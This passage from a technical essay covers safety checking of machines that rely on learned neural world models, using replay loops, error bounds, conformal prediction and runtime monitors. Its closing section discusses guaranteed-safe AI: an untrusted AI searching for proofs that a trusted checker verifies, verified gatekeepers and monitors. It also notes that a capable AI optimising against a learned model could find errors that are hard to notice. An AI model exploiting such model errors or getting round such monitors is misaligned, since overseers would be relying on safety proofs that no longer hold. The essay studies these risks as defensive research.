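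Osband and Van Roy allow random noise, which makes β larger. Their main theorem is that regret, the total reward a controller loses because its model is imperfect, grows roughly with the square root of time, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. This is closest to the third meaning of convergence, because the model can stay wrong in places a good controller has no reason to visit. The theorem applies to an algorithm that draws a model at random according to how plausible the data makes it, then follows the best plan for that model. Exact sampling isn't practical for a large neural network.

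The eluder dimension of a neural network can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a single ReLU neuron, which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, or zero if that total is negative. With d inputs and a weight vector of length at most R, the eluder dimension is at least (R/4ε)^(d/2). For R = 4 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 1,000 for 6 inputs and 10 billion for 20.

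The proof uses the fact that a ReLU neuron can output zero almost everywhere on a sphere of inputs and rise to ε in one small patch. Measuring zero in a thousand other patches doesn't rule this out. In the replay loop, the real system could be harmless everywhere while each retrained network predicted danger in a new patch. Training doesn't usually create such spikes without data to support them, but when it does, a search for extreme predictions is good at finding them.

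A strongly nonlinear system can still have a small eluder dimension if engineers know what kind of rule it follows. Li and colleagues give the example of parity rules, which depend on whether an even number of chosen bits are on. With d bits, these rules have an eluder dimension of at most d, but representing them as an increasing function of a weighted sum would take about 2^(d/2) features.

Li and colleagues also mention that bounds based on the eluder dimension are sometimes too loose to describe how much data a problem needs. Newer versions are meant to be tighter. *Eluder dimension* (2026) leaves out sequences that occur only at large scales, and *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) accounts for how sensitive the model's output is. Both concern bandits, which are problems of choosing repeatedly between options with unknown rewards. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach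 to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) is closer to the replay loop because it concerns learning how a system changes over many steps. No published result appears to give a practical limit on how often a replay can refute a deep world model.

### When no model is exact

Osband and Van Roy assume that the true system belongs to the class of models. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, don't need this assumption. Their method, an extension of an algorithm called DAgger, looks for a controller with a low total cost. In each round it does the following:

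1. Compute a good controller for the current model.
2. Collect half the new data by running this controller on the real system, and the other half from a fixed source of exploration, such as an expert's runs.
3. Fit a new model to all the data collected so far.

Data from the current controller matters because a model fitted once to the exploration data may underestimate the cost of places the data rarely covers. A controller optimised for that model is then likely to go there, much as the humanoid's policies reached situations that their world model predicted wrongly.

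Ross and Bagnell prove that the best controller in the sequence satisfies

cost ≤ cost of π′ + planning error + c × H × (model error + fitting regret),

where π′ is any controller one would like to match. The factor c is the largest ratio between how often π′ visits a state and action and how often the exploration data does. The model error is the lowest average error that any one model in the class achieves on all the collected data. The fitting regret goes to zero over many rounds if the fitting method does as well on average as the best fixed model in hindsight.

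The factor H is γC/(1 − γ)², where C is the range of possible costs per step and γ is a discount that makes later costs count less. For γ = 0.99 and costs between 0 and 1, H is 9,900. A model error of 0.001 can then add 9.9 to a total cost that is at most 100, even when c = 1. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the model is very accurate on the collected data.

The model error also compares probability distributions over the next state. A network that predicts one exact next state has the maximum error wherever it is even slightly wrong. The theorem is therefore useful with continuous states only if the network predicts a distribution, such as a bell curve around its best estimate.

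If the planning works well and the exploration data covers the right places, either the method finds good controllers or no model in the class fits all the collected data well, in which case the engineers need a better class. The guarantee applies to the best controller in the sequence or to a random mixture of them all, but not always to the last one, which most people would keep.

Ross and Bagnell tested the method on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and 4 controls, using linear models that could not represent it exactly. To learn to hover, the method recorded 100 steps per round for 50 rounds. In a harder version, the controls had a delay that the model couldn't represent from the current state, and the method ran for 100 rounds. In both versions, it beat a model fitted once to the same amount of exploration data, with each of three exploration sources. An earlier method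 that used expert data only in the first round improved at first and then stopped. Ross and Bagnell think it lacked exploration data, and they consider an even split between the two kinds of data crucial.

The theorem could also apply to a search for failures, although that wasn't its original purpose. If every unsafe step has a cost of −1 and every other step has a cost of 0, the controller with the lowest cost is the one that causes the most unsafe steps. Provided some model fits well, the method would then find inputs nearly as harmful as any that lead to states covered by the exploration data. These could include failures that the first network missed, because half the data doesn't depend on the network's predictions. But the theorem is about average cost, and a failure that occurs once in a million steps would hardly affect that average.

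### A loop that never ends

If the class of models is too small, every model in it may be wrong for some input. Suppose the real system returns |x| for any x between −1 and 1, and the learned model is a straight line. The line's height at x = 0 is the average of its heights at the two ends. If the line is within 0.5 of the correct value of 1 at both ends, its height at 0 is at least 0.5, but the correct value there is 0. Every line is therefore off by at least 0.5 somewhere.

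The loop can continue forever even if every measurement is perfect. Suppose engineers want an error of at most 0.4, and each round adds a measurement where the line is worst. They start with measurements at −1 and 1. The least-squares line has a height of 1 everywhere, so it is off by 1 at x = 0. A measurement there lowers the line to 0.67, and a second lowers it to 0.5. The error is now 0.5 at −1, 0 and 1. If the search picks 0 again, the line drops to 0.4 and is off by 0.6 at both ends. The next measurements are at the ends and raise the line again.

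With a tolerance of 0.6, retraining would have stopped when the line reached 0.5. With two ReLU neurons instead of a line, the model could fit |x| exactly. In practice, the engineers don't know the true function, but they would notice that the model can't fit its training data, which is the usual sign that a model is too simple.

### Which counterexamples to use

Even with a suitable class of models, the kind of counterexample can affect what the loop learns. Jha and Seshia studied this for counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, in which a learner proposes a program and a checker either accepts it or returns a counterexample. After a counterexample, the learner proposes another program that agrees with all the examples so far. To simplify the mathematics, Jha and Seshia represent a program as a set of whole numbers, each standing for one behaviour.

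The loop must end if there are finitely many candidate programs and every example rules out at least one. Neural networks with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each are also a finite class, but it has 2³²⁰⁰⁰ members. With infinitely many candidates, there is no general guarantee that the loop will end.

For finite classes, Jha and Seshia also give a lower limit on the number of examples, called the teaching dimension. It is the number of examples that a teacher who knows the right program would need to single it out, for the hardest program in the class. If a keypad lock has a million possible codes and none of them opens it, even this teacher would have to try every code to show that, so no choice of counterexamples can make the loop fast.

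For infinite classes, they compared four kinds of counterexample. Always returning the smallest one doesn't let the loop learn anything it couldn't learn from arbitrary ones, because the learner can find the smallest by asking further questions. This suggests that replaying the shortest counterexample first is mainly a convenience, though it may change the number of rounds.

A fixed limit on the size of counterexamples reduces what the loop can learn. For example, if no test lasts longer than a minute, the loop can't learn that the brakes fade after ten minutes.

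Another restriction allows only counterexamples smaller than the largest correct example seen so far, as when testers make small changes to runs that went well. Suppose a machine is safe up to some unknown speed and fails above it, and testers try only speeds below the highest one they know is safe. They will never see a failure, so a model that overestimates the safe speed will pass every test.

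With unlimited memory, this restriction also reduces what the loop can learn. With limited memory, it can help for some classes of programs, because the checker's answers reveal something about earlier examples that the learner no longer has, but it can hurt for others. A loop that trains on each new recording and then deletes it has a similar memory problem. Keeping all the recordings is simpler than recovering lost ones from the checker.

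Jha and Seshia count the loop as converged if, from some round on, it always proposes the same correct program. Their definition doesn't require a way to detect that this has happened. Engineers can't tell whether a neural network has converged in this sense either, because a series of correct predictions doesn't rule out remaining errors.

### When to stop

Engineers therefore need practical rules for stopping, and the reason for stopping affects what they should do next.

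| Reason for stopping | What it signals |
|---|---|
| A replay confirms a counterexample | The machine or the specification needs attention |
| A verifier proves that the network has no counterexamples | The loop has halted for this network |
| The search reaches its limit without finding a counterexample | There may be none, or the search may be too weak |
| All the remaining refuted counterexamples are near misses | The real system comes close to failing, and the network would need to be very accurate to tell the difference |
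| The network can't fit all the stored points | The model is too simple, training stopped too early, a variable is missing, or the data is noisy |
| Newly exposed points get closer and closer to stored ones | The network is becoming steeper between recordings, or the real system varies by chance |
| The error on fresh ordinary runs stops falling | The new data no longer improves the network in normal use |
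| The time or money for replays runs out | Nothing about convergence |

To use these rules, engineers should choose ε and η before the first round. After each round, they should record the largest error on any stored point, the distance from the newly exposed point to the nearest point stored before that replay, and the error on a few fresh runs that the search did not choose. If the error on the fresh runs stays high while the loop finds fewer counterexamples, the network is improving only in the regions the search covers.

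A network can also pass by luck. To check for this before stopping, engineers can train an ensemble on the same recordings and search every network in it for counterexamples. If they find one, a network trained on those recordings can still predict a failure, and that counterexample is worth replaying too.

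## What does a finished loop prove about the real system?

A confirmed replay proves that the real system can fail, however inaccurate the network was, because the engineers have watched it fail. If the loop ends with no counterexamples left, the proof covers only the latest network. The loop replays only the failures the network predicts, so a failure the network misses never leads to a replay.

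In the braking example, the loop ended with a network that predicts a deceleration of at least 7.8 m/s² between 20 and 25 m/s, and therefore a stop within 40.1 m. Its only input is speed, and all its recordings come from a dry road. Suppose the vehicle decelerates at only 4 m/s² on a wet road. From 25 m/s it then needs 78 m to stop, so it hits the wall 50 m away at 15 m/s. It also hits the wall from any other starting speed above 20 m/s. The network still predicts a stop within 40.1 m because its input doesn't include road conditions.

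A verifier can correctly prove that a neural world model never predicts a crash, even if the real vehicle would crash in the rain. More rounds of the loop won't reveal this error, because each search finds no counterexample to replay, so nobody has a reason to test the vehicle in the rain.

Black-box checking looks for failures that the model misses, using a conformance test and an assumed limit on the number of states in the real system. The track study found one such failure by also running cases that the model predicted to be safe. With a neural network, a claim about the real system likewise needs knowledge or measurements that the loop doesn't provide.

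### Adding the error to the prediction

If engineers know that the network's single-step prediction is never off by more than e, they can verify a widened model. Where the network predicts the next state f(s, a), the widened model allows every state s′ with

|s′ − f(s, a)| ≤ e.

The real next state is always among those the widened model allows, so every real run is also a run of the widened model. If no run of the widened model breaks the specification, no real run does either. The widened model covers the real system in the same way an abstraction covers the network.

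From 25 m/s, the vehicle needs to brake at 6.25 m/s² or more to stop before the wall, and the network predicts 7.8 m/s², so the proof holds for any error bound up to 1.55 m/s². On the wet road the network is off by 3.8 m/s², so a correct bound would be at least that large and the widened model would include the crash. If the bound is correct, the method gives the right answer on both roads.

When engineers know the system's equations, a program can prove the bound, as in *Neural Abstractions*. Without equations, they can combine dense samples with Lipschitz constants, using the same quantities as the covering argument. If the error is at most η at every tested point, no state and input lie further than D from a tested point, and K is the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the network and the real system, then

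e ≤ η + K × D.

Suppose the network's error is at most 0.2 m/s² at the tested speeds. For each extra 1 m/s of speed, the network's prediction changes by at most 0.5 m/s² and the real deceleration by at most 1.5 m/s², so K is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. With a test at every whole number of m/s, every speed is within 0.5 m/s of a tested one, and the bound is 1.2 m/s². The widened model then brakes from 25 m/s at 6.6 m/s² or more and stops within 47.3 m. With tests only at 20 and 25 m/s, the bound at 22.5 m/s is 5.2 m/s². The widened model may then brake at only 2.6 m/s² and need 97 m to stop, so the proof fails even though the vehicle is safe.

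The weak point is the constant for the real vehicle, which the tests can't establish because a system that changes more steeply between two tested speeds would give the same results. The constant has to come from physics or knowledge of the design. The bound also covers only the conditions tested. Engineers could add wetness as an input and test many levels of it, but the number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If the model predicts one step at a time, the widening happens at every step, so after a long run the widened model may allow almost any outcome.

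### Counting fresh runs

Another option is to test the real system on runs chosen at random from the conditions it will meet in use. As with repeated replays, n independent runs that each fail with probability p are all safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this is still at least 5% is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 9.5% for 30 runs, 1% for 300 and 0.1% for 3,000. For large n the limit is close to 3/n, so it takes about 3 million runs without a failure to show that fewer than one run in a million fails.

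The limit covers failures the network misses, because the network plays no part in choosing the runs. Suppose it rains during 10% of stops and, independently of the weather, 10% of stops begin above 20 m/s. Then 1% of stops combine both conditions and end in the wall, and 300 random stops have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the engineers do all 300 on the same dry afternoon, they have no chance of seeing one. Random selection has to cover everything that varies in use, including things nobody thought to measure.

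Replays from the loop don't count towards n, because the search chose starting states and inputs where the network predicts a failure. They don't test for the failures the network misses, which occur where it predicts safety. Even if a thousand predicted crashes on a dry road don't happen in the replays, the car could still crash on every fast stop in the rain. The replays are also a poor test of the retrained network's accuracy, because it was trained on them.

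The count also has to start again whenever the engineers change the machine. If they keep changing it and running another 300 tests until a batch has no failures, the machine may eventually pass by luck. A machine that fails in 1% of runs has a 4.9% chance of passing each batch, so it has about a 50% chance of passing at least one of 14 batches.

A test of this kind doesn't need a world model. The loop can make a clean result more likely by finding failures that engineers can fix before the final tests, but the statistical claim depends only on the fresh runs.

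### Limiting the error from a few runs

Conformal prediction uses fresh runs to bound the network's error rather than the failure rate. Suppose engineers make 19 random stops and the network's worst error in stopping distance is 2 m. The next stop comes from the same conditions, so each of the 20 stops is equally likely to have the largest error. The new stop's error is therefore at most 2 m with at least 95% probability. Since the network never predicts more than 40.1 m, the vehicle stops within 42.1 m with at least that probability.

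In general, engineers take m fresh runs and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For a guarantee of 1 − ε, they set the limit at the error in position (m + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. This works for any network, but a badly trained one gives a limit too large to be useful.

This limit also holds for other specifications. If someone moves the wall to 45 m, the same 19 stops still show that the next one is safe with at least 95% probability. If the engineers only counted safe runs, they would have to recheck the recordings for each new specification.

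The 95% is an average over all the sets of 19 stops the engineers might have made. An unlucky set can contain only easy stops and give a limit that is too low. There is about a 14% chance that the engineers' set gives a limit that more than one in ten future stops will exceed.

*Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) applies this to whole trajectories. Its method trains a network on simulator runs, computes all the states the network can reach, and widens that set by the conformal limit. An earlier method set a separate limit for each variable at each time step. With 6 variables and 50 steps there are 300 limits, and a 95% guarantee for all of them together requires each to hold with 99.98% probability, which takes at least 5,999 runs. The newer method scales the errors to make them comparable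 and uses only the largest one in each run, so 19 runs are again enough in principle. It also trains the network to reduce a high quantile of its errors, because training on the average squared error can leave a few very large errors, which determine the limit.

Their fresh runs come from a simulator, so they have to allow for a difference between simulated and real runs. One measure of this difference is the total variation distance τ, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two assign to any event. To keep a guarantee of 1 − ε, they use a higher quantile of the simulated errors, at the level

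(1 + 1/m)(1 − ε + τ).

With 1,000 runs, ε = 0.05 and τ = 0.03, this is the 98.1% quantile instead of the 95.1% quantile. If τ is at least as large as ε, the method gives no finite limit. For example, if all the tests take place on a dry road and 10% of real stops happen in the rain, τ can be as large as 0.1, which rules out any guarantee of 90% or more. The engineers have to supply τ. Estimating it requires data from the real system, and with enough real runs they could apply conformal prediction to those directly.

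### Staying close to the old controller

Conditions can also change because the controller does, as when the humanoid's policies moved into situations that their world model predicted wrongly. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, limit the damage by keeping the new controller close to the old one. Let D be the largest factor by which the new controller raises the probability of any action in any state, and let γ be the discount on later rewards. If D is below 1/γ, the new controller's total reward in the real environment differs from its total reward in the model by at most

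N × (L_R/γ + K_V × L_P) / (1/D − γ).

Here N is the average episode length under the old controller. L_R and L_P are the model's average errors in predicting the reward and the next state, measured on the old controller's runs. K_V depends on the model's Lipschitz constants and converts an error in the state into an error in total reward.

Suppose γ is 0.9, episodes last 100 steps on average, and the bracket is 0.001. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the discounted total is at most 10. The bound is 1.0 if the controller stays the same and 1.9 if it raises some action's probability by 5%. At 10%, the bound is 11, which is useless because it exceeds the maximum total. For γ = 0.99, the theorem holds only for increases below about 1%.

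Delgrange and colleagues also prove that if a controller improves enough in the model, it improves in the real environment too. So engineers could improve the controller in small steps and collect new data after each one.

The theorem has limits as a safety guarantee. Like Ross and Bagnell's theorem, it concerns an average, which a rare crash barely changes. Engineers could define the reward as −1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, but then the errors must be tiny. To keep the discounted crash probability within 0.01 of the model's value in the 5% example, the bracket would have to be about 0.000005. The controller also has to choose its actions at random. If it always takes the same action in a given state, the theorem applies only if the controller never changes. The environment has to stay the same too, so the theorem doesn't cover changes in the weather.

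An algorithm based on this theory performed better overall than PPO on 57 Atari games. In practice it only discourages large changes to the controller, because a strict limit is much harder to enforce.

### Watching the error during use

Engineers can also check the model while the system is running. ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, starts with a model written as equations and proved safe. It then derives a test of whether the change measured at each step is one the model allows. The safety proof applies to the run as long as the test passes, and a fallback controller takes over if it fails.

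The same idea could work for a widened network. The engineers would prove that the network is safe for some assumed error bound e. They can't prove that the bound holds, so the machine would check it while it runs by comparing each prediction with the next measurement.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, built a monitor for world models that use camera images. At each step, the model predicts the next latent state, and an encoder infers the actual one from the new image. The distance between the two is the prediction error. The monitor then works as follows:

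1. It adds the error to a list of recent errors and takes a high quantile of the list as a radius.
2. It searches all the latent states within this radius of the next prediction for the one with the lowest safety value. This value is a learned estimate of how safe the robot can stay from that state.
3. If the lowest value falls below a threshold, a safety controller replaces the normal one.

The quantile adapts to how well the radius has worked. The monitor aims for errors to exceed the radius in a fraction α of the steps, and updates a second number, α_t, by the rule

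α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − miss),

where miss is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 if it didn't. The radius is the quantile at level 1 − α_t, up to a fixed maximum. In the robot arm experiments, α was 0.2 and λ was 0.05. Each miss lowers α_t by 0.04, which enlarges the radius, and each success raises it by 0.01.

One of Cao and Bansal's tests closely resembles the wet road. A simulated car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in any of the 1,500 training runs. With an existing safety filter that relies on disagreement within an ensemble, the car crashed because the networks all made similar wrong predictions. A second filter, which checks whether the safety values are consistent, also failed because the values came from the same wrong model. The prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, and Cao and Bansal's monitor steered it away from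 the obstacle in time.

The paper also reports tests on a physical arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, using open-loop replays of recorded runs. When the images reached the model ten steps late, the paper's filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the other filters. In simulated tests with a deliberately mismatched model, the ensemble filter had the fewest failures, but it often stalled the robot before the task was finished.

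Cao and Bansal state that their method reacts to errors and gives no formal safety guarantee. Their theorem limits only how often the error exceeds the radius, and the limit is weak. With the settings for the physical arm and a run of 150 steps (ten seconds), it guarantees with 75% probability that the error exceeds the radius in at most 56% of the steps. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not hold once the safety controller intervenes.

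A monitor can also detect an error too late, when no safe action remains. On the wet road, the vehicle can measure its weak deceleration only after it starts braking. If it is moving at 25 m/s and the wall is 50 m away, braking can no longer prevent the crash. If it had measured the weak deceleration at an earlier, slower stop, it could have stayed below 20 m/s.

### A planner that was safe in its model

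Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, measures what happens when a system enforces safety only in its model. The real environment is a simulator in which a robot must drive to one goal after another without touching hazards, and an episode ends at the first violation. The world model learned from a fixed set of recordings.

At each step, the planner looks for a sequence of actions that earns a high reward and doesn't approach the hazards too quickly, according to a learned estimate of the distance to them. It replaces the network with a linear approximation around the current plan, solves the simpler problem, and repeats. If this converges, the program can certify that the plan is safe in the model and that no small change would improve it.

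On the easier of the two tasks, with no extra safety margin, the program certified 97% of the plans, but 57% of episodes ended in a violation. With a margin of 0.5 m, it certified 58% of the plans, and violations fell to 7%. If a plan passes just outside a hazard in the model, a small prediction error is enough to make it hit the hazard in the real environment. A margin can absorb that error, much as a widened model can.

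Too large a margin can increase violations. On the harder task, which has more obstacles, violations fell from 37% without a margin to 13% with a margin of 0.1 or 0.2 m, then rose to 43% with 0.5 m. At 0.5 m, the planner more often found no safe plan nearby.

In the main comparison, which combines both tasks and all margins of at least 0.1 m, 21% of episodes ended in a violation even though the plans were safe in the model. The rate was 25% for each of two planners that try large numbers of random plans, a difference that could be due to chance.

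For each planner, 93–98% of violations followed a plan that had already failed the safety check in the model, but the robot carried it out anyway because it had no fallback. Most of these failures therefore weren't simple missed predictions. Some may still have begun with one, since an earlier plan that looked safe could have led the robot to a place with no safe way out. Younger suggests using failed checks as warnings that trigger a fallback controller. Judging by these results, this could prevent many of the violations, as long as a safe action remains when the warning comes.

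### Should safety proofs rest on learned world models?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and others, proposes giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. The approach combines a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the AI meets the specification in that model.

The case for proof is that it covers every situation in the model, while tests cover only the situations someone tried. An untrusted AI can also search for the proof, because a small, trusted program can check the result. Reviewers can then concentrate on the model and the specification, which people still have to trust. This is attractive if nobody can show that the AI itself is reliable. In an interview reported in Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, Dalrymple said that the science needed to show this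 probably won't arrive in time, given the economic pressure, and that the next best option is to control and mitigate the harm.

The main objection is that a proof can be correct while the model is wrong, as in the wet road example. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that for the physical world such proofs can at best cover rough approximations over short periods. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions alone don't establish safety. The problem is worse when something optimises against a learned model, as the humanoid's policies did, and a more capable AI would presumably find errors that are harder to notice.

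One reply is that the model only has to include what will happen among the possibilities it allows, as a widened network does, rather than predict it exactly. The Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British public research agency, takes this approach. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme's theory teams look for ways to describe different kinds of uncertainty and to build models that allow at least everything the real system can do. This answers the objection in principle, but someone still has to show that the model leaves nothing out. If the model allows too much, the verifier may be unable to prove that any useful action is safe.

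The programme's models also differ from the learned world models in this loop because human experts and AI agents are meant to write them together in a formal language that people can inspect. A reviewer can see that a braking model has no term for the road surface and ask what happens in the rain. That omission is much harder to spot in a network with a billion weights. Such a system can still use learned networks, for instance as controllers, so the dispute about learned world models covers only part of the proposal.

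When the programme began in 2024, it planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI for its proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that it had stopped selecting that team because general AI systems were improving faster than he had expected. He thought they would soon gain many of the necessary abilities anyway.

In version 2.0 of the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the current director, Ammann, moves the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for modelling and proof. The original thesis also set out a hope of building a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verified "gatekeepers". Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely and focuses on making society more resilient. The programme has £59 million in total and is due to end in 2027. As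 of September 2026, it was accepting applications for cybersecurity projects.

The gap between model and reality is relatively small in cybersecurity, because a proof about a program can use the program's own code instead of a model learned from recordings. Ammann points to an earlier American programme in which verified software, including the core of an operating system, ran on real machines and withstood sustained attacks by testers. One of the machines was a helicopter with people on board. The proofs didn't need a model of physical conditions such as the weather, but they still assumed that the hardware worked as described.

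Physical systems remain a later goal. The thesis describes a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller for them, with a certificate for the three working together. The monitor would check whether new observations still fit the mathematical model.
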